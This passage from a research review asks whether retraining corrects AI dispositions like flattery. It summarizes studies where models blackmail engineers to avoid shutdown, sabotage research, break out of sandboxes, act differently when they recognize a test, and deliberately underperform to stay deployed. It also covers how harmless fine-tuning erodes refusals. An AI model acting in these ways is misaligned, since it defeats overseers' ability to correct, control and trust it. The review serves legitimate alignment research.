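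The same applies across subjects. If the firm reinforces candor only on budgets, the assistant can earn full reward and still flatter customers about their slogans and business names. Flattery on different subjects may come from shared weights, in which case candor could spread by itself, but the reward doesn't require it. How broadly such fixes spread in production models is an empirical question. To avoid relying on that spread, the firm would have to reward candor on many kinds of request and have the grader mark down empty praise even when the reply mentions the rent.

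## Can retraining change a broad disposition, or only the tested behavior?

Retraining can change a model's behavior well beyond the situations in its training examples, and the change seems to spread furthest when the examples teach a reason along with the right action. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 it published tests of what models do when a company is about to replace them.

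In one test, the model works as a company's email agent and reads emails showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer called off the shutdown. Researchers call such a test a *honeypot* because it gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehavior in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

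They first asked where the behavior came from. Post-training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They favor the last explanation. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar role the model may have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also found that misbehavior fell during further reinforcement learning, but that run rewarded only harmless behavior, so the drop doesn't rule out training for other skills as a cause.

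### Showing the right action or explaining it

Training on scenarios much like the tests reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios, each of which gave an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option.

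This was close to the smallest possible correction. Claude had written the replies itself and the researchers had removed the bad ones, so the model learned little from them that it didn't already do most of the time.

The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the replies. Claude wrote them under instructions describing an AI that opposes deception, openly objects to rules it finds unjust and leaves the final decision to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to reply this way without them. The assistant declined the unethical option in both the old and new examples, but it reasoned more about its ethical obligations in the new ones. Misbehavior fell to about 3%.

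| Examples used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

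In the most efficient training examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without a person's approval. Claude declines to name a figure, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests that automation act alone only when its actions are easy to reverse. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests, even though the advice involved no tools and no threat to the model.

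The quality of the replies mattered more than their subject. Claude wrote each reply with guidance from its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the reply to fit the constitution better. Without this rewriting, training on advice left misbehavior at 19%, hardly lower than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their comparison supports this, since the action was the same in both sets of test-like scenarios. But the better replies also portrayed a more open and deferential character, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the character.

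### Why training on the test can hide a fault

Suppose the accounting firm thinks a correction was equally likely to have made its assistant candid in general or only about the subject used in training. The firm tests the assistant on unsound budgets. If it also trained the assistant on budgets, the assistant would pass in either case, so a pass leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If it trained the assistant on customers' questions about hiring instead, a generally candid assistant might pass the budget test 90% of the time and a narrowly corrected one 10%. A pass would then raise the odds of a general change to 9 to 1.

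Training on the test therefore makes the test useless as evidence, even when it improves the model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

The experimental models showed the same difference. On a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better than those trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. A milder form of the problem remains. The researchers tried many sets of examples and judged them partly by their honeypot scores, and choosing the best of many variants on one test tends to make it look a little better than it is.

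Good honeypot scores also don't cover every kind of misbehavior. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic published four new case studies in which models from several developers misbehaved, for example by sabotaging code or assisting fraud.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining. Claude wrote a large collection of blog posts, podcast transcripts, essays and other documents about its constitution. The researchers trained a base model on these documents, then gave it a modest amount of general chat training so that it would answer as an assistant.

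The documents taught the constitution better than questions and answers with the same content did. The researchers suggest that a model mostly learns facts from documents and learns from chats how an assistant behaves. A chat in which the assistant states facts new to the model may therefore teach it that assistants make things up.

Some of the documents were stories about AI characters who behave well. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and explained what the character was thinking and feeling. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments because it covers blackmail alone, in models with only general chat training. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.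 Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories' emphasis on emotional health mattered, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

A model can learn to describe a character without adopting it. Models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, so they had probably absorbed some of it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Because of this gap and the effect of changing the AI's name, a firm that adapts another developer's model and renames it should test the correction under the new name.

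Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on the documents, and used reinforcement learning to train all four in settings that reward harmless behavior. The three kept their advantage. This is a mild test of durability because the rewards favored the same behavior as the documents.

A simple change to the reinforcement learning also helped. The researchers took chats in which users make harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and made its standing instructions more varied. Misbehavior in the honeypots then fell somewhat faster, although the users' requests were unchanged. A model that practices good behavior in a wider range of settings seems less likely to treat that behavior as a rule for chats alone.

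### How one set of examples can teach two values

Training examples often fit more than one lesson, and the text a model was trained on earlier can determine which one it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two versions of a *model spec*, a developer's description of how its model should behave. Both versions gave the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture.

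Researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then trained both on identical chats about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

The accounting firm's examples are ambiguous in the same way. A reply such as "Your budget leaves out the rent" fits a general habit of honesty, a narrow rule about rent, or a tendency to find fault with everything. All three can fit the training examples equally well, so the model can't tell from them which one the firm intends. Documents that explain why the firm wants candor, and when it wants encouragement, could resolve the ambiguity.

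Li and colleagues then tried the method on honeypots like Anthropic's. Part of their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The example conversations were single exchanges without tools. The table shows how often two models with 32 billion weights misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
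| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents also cut the number of examples needed to reach a given rate by a factor of 10 to 60. But with up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misbehavior without the documents. At that point the honeypots could no longer show a difference between the two methods, so the documents' advantage may shrink for models that get a lot of post-training.

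Models were also less likely to reinterpret rules to justify harmful actions when their training explained the values behind each rule. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the explanations, and one added detailed subrules of the same total length. Qwen2.5 models reinterpreted the rules this way in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules, and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2%, and 0%. Both additions also lowered overall misbehavior.

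The document methods are awkward for correcting a deployed model because they are applied before post-training. To use them in the same way, the accounting firm would have to go back to the base model, train it on the documents and repeat the post-training, which would produce a new assistant with its own strengths and faults.

### What did the training do to capabilities?

*Teaching Claude Why* gives no scores for mathematics, coding or general knowledge after any of this training, so it can't show whether the corrections weakened those skills. This gap is important because the replies that worked best were further from what the model would normally have written. If the forgetting law that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed holds here, a broader change in behavior should also do more damage to other skills.

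There are some reasons for optimism. The dataset was small, at three million tokens, and its replies varied with the user's problem, unlike the identical refusals that did so much harm to s1.1-32B. Anthropic has also used these methods in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, and its models have continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains over Opus 5 in coding, mathematics and science. But other training could have made up for a loss, and comparing two releases can't reveal that.

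### Why a new model is not a patched one

Successive versions of Anthropic's strongest model appear at first to show a correction that worked. After Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

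Anthropic, which released Mythos 5.2 in November, tested whether its models would break out of a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment for running programs safely. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that coding, reasoning and vision improved over the same period, and that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

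This is what a principal wants from a correction, but Mythos 5.2 is a different model, two releases later. A developer can change the training data, the rewards and the amount of training between releases, so the comparison can't show which change lowered the rate. It also can't show whether the same change would have worked on Mythos 5 itself, or how much it would have weakened that model's skills. Opus 5.5, which belongs to another line of Claude models, scored 3.3% on the same test, which makes it more likely that the improvement came from a change Anthropic made across its models.

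Newer models can also behave worse than the ones they replace. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A firm that replaces its flattering assistant with a newer model would have to recheck every behavior it wants to keep, because nothing ensures that the new model will behave like the old one.

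### When the model recognizes the test

Honeypots are less informative if the model recognizes them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well only when it identifies a possible test could score perfectly and still misbehave in real use.

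Could test recognition explain the whole drop in sandbox-breaking? Suppose Mythos 5.2 always behaves when it recognizes a test and otherwise misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 did. If it recognizes a share *r* of the tests, then

measured rate = (1 − *r*) × 39%

For a measured rate of 3.1%, *r* must be 92%, and AISI's figure of 96% is high enough. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a much lower figure from a different measure, Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an automated audit. Recognition of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. If *r* were 43%, the measured rate would be 22%, so most of the drop would have to be real.

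The lower figure is closer to the one needed for the calculation, because a model can mention that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. But neither figure comes from the sandbox test, and cheema objects that Anthropic's wording makes the 43% hard to interpret. Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how much recognizing a test changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

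It is not obvious whether recognizing a test makes a model behave better. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, Meta's model Muse Spark named the organizations that test AI models and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed so that its developer would keep it in use.

Corrective training can make models better at recognizing tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in training a model not to scheme against its developers. The team removed every training example in which the model showed awareness of being tested, but that awareness still rose during a short training run. A drop in misbehavior after corrective training may therefore reflect partly a better disposition and partly a greater ability to recognize tests.

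AISI's follow-up to the Mythos 5 incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), has the same ambiguity. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Teaching a model why an action is harmful is therefore no substitute for checking what it does.

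METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, weighed evidence of this kind in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to their training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR's main reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable, and Mythos 5.2 came out after the review.

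The accounting firm can check its correction more easily by counting how often the assistant flatters customers in real conversations before and after the retraining, where there is no test to recognize. A developer can't do the same for blackmail, because it is rare in ordinary use and a single real case would be a serious failure.

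## Does a correction survive later training?

Suppose the accounting firm has corrected its assistant, which now mentions missing rent without being asked. In January the tax rules change, and the firm fine-tunes the assistant on several thousand questions and answers about the new rules. Candor is now the old behavior, and none of the tax examples exercise it, so the correction can fade, just as the assistant's bookkeeping skills could fade during the correction.

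Most research on this problem has studied one disposition, refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens it, sometimes badly, but a small amount of replay usually prevents most of the loss.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

The first report came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, posed 330 harmful requests, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The share of answers given the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, did somewhat less damage. Safety consistently fell more in some categories of request, such as fraud, so a firm that checks only one category could miss the change.

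Mixing 250 to 1,000 refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer to about a fifth of the requests.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper collapse in newer models. For two assistants with 7 to 8 billion weights, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests they answered and their scores on a broad knowledge test after training on harmless Alpaca examples.

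| Training | Llama 3.1, harmful answers | Llama 3.1, knowledge | Qwen2.5, harmful answers | Qwen2.5, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 100 examples, adapter | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, adapter | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

The training settings probably explain part of the collapse. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples also cut Llama's knowledge score by more than half, so it damaged the whole model. Qi and colleagues used the recommended settings for Llama and saw much smaller losses. Even so, refusals were more fragile than knowledge, and more safety training beforehand made little difference. After training on 10,000 additional refusal examples, Llama answered none of the harmful requests, but after further training on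 100 harmless examples, it answered 59.6% of them.

The refusals were easy to recover. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful replies back to 0% after training on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each reply with an apology, without any retraining, lowered one Llama version's rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The models could apparently still detect harmful requests, but detecting them no longer led to refusal. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that ten examples can restore a chat model's refusals.

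### Treating the correction as the first task

If a model can forget a correction, the methods that protect old skills should protect the correction too. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested six of these methods. They first taught LLaMA2-7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. Then they simulated a company fine-tuning the model on a customer's data for school mathematics, labeling movie reviews as positive or negative, or writing Python programs. Every run trained a low-rank adapter.

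Elastic weight consolidation, learning without forgetting, A-GEM and dark experience replay appeared in earlier sections, though here learning without forgetting matches the model's internal states on the customer's examples. *Refresh learning* replays stored refusals and takes a noisy "unlearning" step before each training step, to keep the model from memorizing old material too rigidly. *Model merging* compares how far each weight moved during the two stages of training and keeps the larger change. The methods that use stored safety examples had 250 for mathematics and reviews and 500 for programming, or 5% of the customer's data.

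The table gives the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over three tests, and the score on the customer's task, all in percent.

| Method | Math, harmful | Math, score | Reviews, harmful | Reviews, score | Code, harmful | Code, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
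| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Model merging | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

The three methods that used stored safety examples kept harmful answers below 2%. Elastic weight consolidation did poorly on both measures, as it had in other language-model experiments.

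Alssum and colleagues rank dark experience replay first, but on harmless data A-GEM did about as well and lost less accuracy. When they made a tenth of the customer's examples harmful, A-GEM answered between 6.8% and 16.6% of harmful requests, and dark experience replay between 1.7% and 5.9%. This is probably because A-GEM only blocks steps that conflict with the stored refusals and, as in the two-weight model, doesn't repair earlier drift, while dark experience replay pulls the model back after it drifts. Dark experience replay also stores scores from harmful prompts, where the refusal matters, whereas learning without forgetting can only match the old model on the customer's mathematics or reviews.

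The main difficulty with replay also disappears here, because the old model's outputs now show the corrected behavior instead of the fault. The firm can save the candid assistant's scores on a few hundred budgets and replay them in every later update.

Replay also preserves overcorrection. In the runs with some harmful data, the model refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests that sounded harmful when trained with dark experience replay, compared with 1.4% to 3.0% when trained with learning without forgetting. With replay, an assistant that had become too critical of sound budgets would probably stay that way.

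Alssum and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, but only on mathematics. Dark experience replay cut harmful answers from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma, with little or no loss of mathematical skill. The models had 2 to 7 billion weights, each learned only one later task, and refusal was the only disposition tested. Refusal may be unusually easy to store, because a few hundred examples cover what is mostly one kind of reply, whereas candor depends on the details of each budget.

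### Which harmless examples do the most damage?

A developer could also leave out the training examples that threaten the correction. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the size of the gradient that each of the 15,000 examples in the Dolly dataset produced. They then trained copies of two assistants on 3,000 examples each, choosing those with the largest gradients, those nearest the median, or a random set. Qwen2.5-7B originally answered 2.1% of harmful requests. After training, it answered 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, 12.7% with the random set and 5.8% with the near-median examples. The three sets ranked in the same order for Llama 3.1 8B.

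The content of the damaging examples looked ordinary. Many asked for a classification or the answer to a closed question, and their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, against 54.6 for the middle group. The assistants would normally have written much more, so they gave each short answer a low probability, which produced a large gradient. This fits Prashant and colleagues' result that surprising (low-probability) examples cause the most forgetting.

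Bach and colleagues then trained three assistants on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Their method kept the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients were closest to the median. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered, averaged over the four stages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
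| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Middling gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Random selection also helped, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from training on less data. Limiting the size of large gradients without leaving out any examples barely helped Qwen2.5, at 31.2%, so the kind of example seems to matter as well as the size of the step.

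Leaving out the surprising examples didn't lower average scores on the new tasks, which rose by 1.8 points for Qwen2.5 and 3.9 for Qwen3 and stayed level for Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead protected refusals better, at 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method also needs 51% more computation. A firm that teaches a model new tax rules can't drop every surprising example, because the changed rules are themselves surprising.

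Training on short answers does not always do much damage. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, the movie-review task, whose answers are just labels, did far less damage than mathematics. A model may learn such a uniform format quickly, after which the examples stop producing large gradients. Dolly, by contrast, mixes short answers with many other kinds. Neither team tested this explanation.

Choosing examples by gradient direction was less reliable. Guo and colleagues picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but after training on those examples, Llama answered more than half of the harmful requests.

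### Do models drift back toward their pretraining?

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for this fragility. Safety training may change only the first few words of a reply or only a small share of the weights, or later training may push the weights out of a region where the model is safe. The broadest explanation is that models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more data than any correction.

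Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency *elasticity*. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data, with limited room. When a small new dataset arrives, the model gives up some accuracy on the older ones, and it saves the most by giving up accuracy on the smallest. They derive a rule like the one for springs joined end to end, in which the stiffer spring stretches less:

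size of dataset × change in the model's distance from it ≈ the same for every dataset

If pretraining used a trillion tokens and the correction used 10 million, the same disturbance moves the model 100,000 times as far from the correction as from pretraining, measured by KL divergence. The rule assumes a particular statistical shape for the data. It also treats all the datasets as if the model learned them together, although real training happens in sequence.

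Ji and colleagues tested whether a model returns to an earlier state of fine-tuning more easily than it moves to a later one. They saved copies of three Llama models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on text generated by earlier ones, and earlier copies on text generated by later ones. The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is weak evidence, because the earlier copies' text may have been easier to predict.

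In the other, more telling experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a behavior, such as writing in a positive tone, and then on a smaller number of examples of the opposite. Models with more of the original training started out better at the behavior but lost it faster, and the decline then leveled off. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. Consistent with this, Bach and colleagues found that training on the examples with the largest gradients left models closer to their pretrained versions than training on examples with middling gradients did.

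Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, accept that models rebound but argue that a pull toward pretraining only partly explains this. They taught models a behavior, reversed it until the models' scores returned to where they started, and then taught it again. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned. Models that had fully returned to their pretrained state would all have relearned at the same speed, so the original training had left a trace that did not appear in the scores.

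Their theory also links the rebound to variety. In its simplest form, for the first word of a reply, the force on a behavior such as candor is

rebound = −*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is the share of replies that are candid, *C* is the sum of the squared probabilities of the words that open candid replies, and *F* is the same sum for flattering ones. Suppose 90% of the assistant's replies are candid and the flattering ones have five equally common openings, so *F* is 0.2. If every candid reply opens with the same word, *C* is 1 and the rebound is −0.88. With ten equally common openings, *C* is 0.1 and the rebound is only −0.07.

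Results from safety training experiments matched this prediction. Models trained on refusals that followed a fixed template lost them faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training used only ordinary instructions. Varied examples therefore seem to make a correction last longer, as well as doing less damage to reasoning than the identical refusals in Huang, Hu and colleagues' safety-tax experiment.

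The theory covers only supervised training on limited data, and the experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Still, the hidden trace is further evidence that a fault may return quickly even after training has removed it from the test results.

### Where in the order of training should a correction come?

The simplest answer is to train the correction in last, so that no later training can weaken it. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a sequence in which all skill training comes first and safety training is the final stage before release. Guo and colleagues' results support this order, since a few dozen examples restored refusals after training on thousands of harmless ones. But the final stage can damage skills learned earlier, as the safety tax shows. The correction also stops being last once the model is updated again. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, points out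 that developers keep revising models after release and that each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established.

Developers who publish their methods increasingly end training with a stage that repairs losses from earlier stages. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, says that reinforcement learning on one goal after another gradually degraded earlier abilities. In the last stage, the model writes replies to prompts from each earlier stage and is trained toward the probabilities of the checkpoint saved at the end of that stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that ordering the stages carefully reduced forgetting but did not end it, so its developers used the best earlier checkpoint for each kind of test as a teacher. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also combines several teachers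 this way.

These stages resemble dark experience replay, except that the teachers score the model's new replies instead of supplying stored scores. The published accounts mostly concern skills such as reasoning, but the accounting firm could use the same design for a disposition. The newly corrected assistant would be the teacher on requests for an opinion, and the latest version would be the teacher on tax questions.

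Another option is to mix the correction into every later round of training. This worked in *Unforgotten Safety*, where Alssum and colleagues mixed in 5% of stored examples from the model's own safety training. Their best method also replayed the model's scores on those examples. Mixing refusals into Alpaca helped much less for Qi and colleagues, who used refusals from an outside dataset on a model whose original safety training had relied on reinforcement learning. Mixing probably works best when the firm keeps the data and outputs from the correction itself. Rewards can play the same role in reinforcement learning, as they may have done for Anthropic's document-trained models.

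A correction may last longer if it comes much earlier in training. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and post-training. Three Qwen3 base models wrote their own explanations of how to handle 185,000 harmful and ordinary requests, then trained on those explanations. The share of harmful requests they answered fell from 25–34% to 5–8%. Their general scores rose, probably in part because base models are poor at answering questions. They kept most of their safety through later supervised training and reinforcement learning that contained no safety material.

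Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, rewrote harmful pretraining text to explain its dangers and added refusals, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of a small model's 600 billion pretraining tokens. Starting at 20% was among the safest choices both right after pretraining and after later fine-tuning on mathematics.

Neither method can repair a deployed model directly. The developer has to go back to the base model, or further, and repeat everything that followed. A firm can repeat less training if it kept the version from just before its correction. It would train that version on the new tax rules and then run the correction again with the examples it already has. Because the correction would come last, the tax training could not undo it, but the firm would have to check that the model still applied the new tax rules.

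## Can the same model be corrected again and again?

A firm that runs an assistant for several years will probably need to correct it more than once. After the firm corrects the assistant's flattery, customers may complain that it repeats private details, and a later update may bring the flattery back. Each round of training starts from weights that earlier rounds changed, so a method that works once may not work a fifth or tenth time. Language models often recover from recent damage after training on a few hundred examples or fewer, but in an experiment with five rounds, safety and general ability both slowly declined. Much smaller networks that learned thousands of tasks in a row eventually lost most of their ability to learn.

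### A few examples can undo recent damage

Kaczér and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the general bad behavior that can follow narrow bad training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how hard it is to reverse. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on correct code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to a set of 44 test prompts were malicious or unethical, due to a single ambiguous answer. Training on unrelated correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The researchers say in one place that 120 examples were needed and in another that 200 were, but both are far fewer than the original 6,000.

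They caution that only this specific type of misalignment has proved easy to reverse. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with correct code ended up less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Training on health advice may have stopped the misalignment from spreading to other subjects without removing the original habit of writing insecure code.

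Emergent misalignment may be unusually easy to remove because it is a late and shallow change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned consistently. Where misalignment appeared, it came late in training, and stopping before then kept an average of 93% of the skill being taught.

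GPT-4o had also behaved well before the damage, so the repair only had to restore an earlier disposition. A small repair might work just as well for the accounting firm's assistant if it began to flatter customers after a recent update. But if it has flattered them since its first post-training, there is no earlier disposition to restore, and these results are little help in estimating how many examples the firm would need.

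### A repaired model can still misbehave in familiar settings

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. By the end, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the insecure-code examples. Misaligned answers became about ten times as common, at 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

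That rate is roughly 10 answers out of 2,400, and most of them came from two of the eight questions, so the remaining fault was small. The researchers found the same pattern with a different set of harmless examples and with DeepSeek-V3.1.

Mixing in harmless examples from the start, instead of adding them afterward, hid most of the misalignment. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% with the Python instruction. This is a reason for caution about the defense that Kaczér and colleagues tested, in which harmless examples stopped most of the spread of bad behavior. Their general questions did not imitate the training data either, so they may have missed some of the misalignment.

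The accounting firm should therefore test for flattery with prompts like the ones where the assistant learned it. If the assistant learned to flatter in conversations that began with a pasted spreadsheet, testing it with questions about business plans in plain sentences could show a complete recovery even though it still flatters customers who paste in spreadsheets.

### Why unrelated examples can repair a model

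Unrelated material other than correct health advice can also repair a model. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared four sets of 2,000 examples on a copy of GPT-4.1 that narrow training had misaligned. The sets contained correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, and a task in which the model read two summaries of a news article and had to pick the one it had written.

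The researchers averaged the model's misalignment over four tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests covered common misconceptions, open-ended questions, and two scenarios in which the model could disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague. All four sets reduced the average from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. The model that had practiced recognizing its own summaries still made more errors about common misconceptions than the others, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.12 to 0.15.

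Tagade and colleagues suspect that a repair works by restoring a skill that the bad training had damaged. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B to count the words in a text after each of three kinds of bad training. This practice partly reversed the misalignment when the bad training had badly damaged the model's ability to count words, reversed it when the damage was slight, and had no effect when the bad training had improved that ability.

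Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the second fits poorly because the model recovered a great deal after losing little of the skill. The researchers suggest that counting practice may have restored other skills too. But the third case shows that harmless training does not automatically repair a model. A firm whose assistant has recently gone wrong could check which skills declined at the same time and include them in the retraining.

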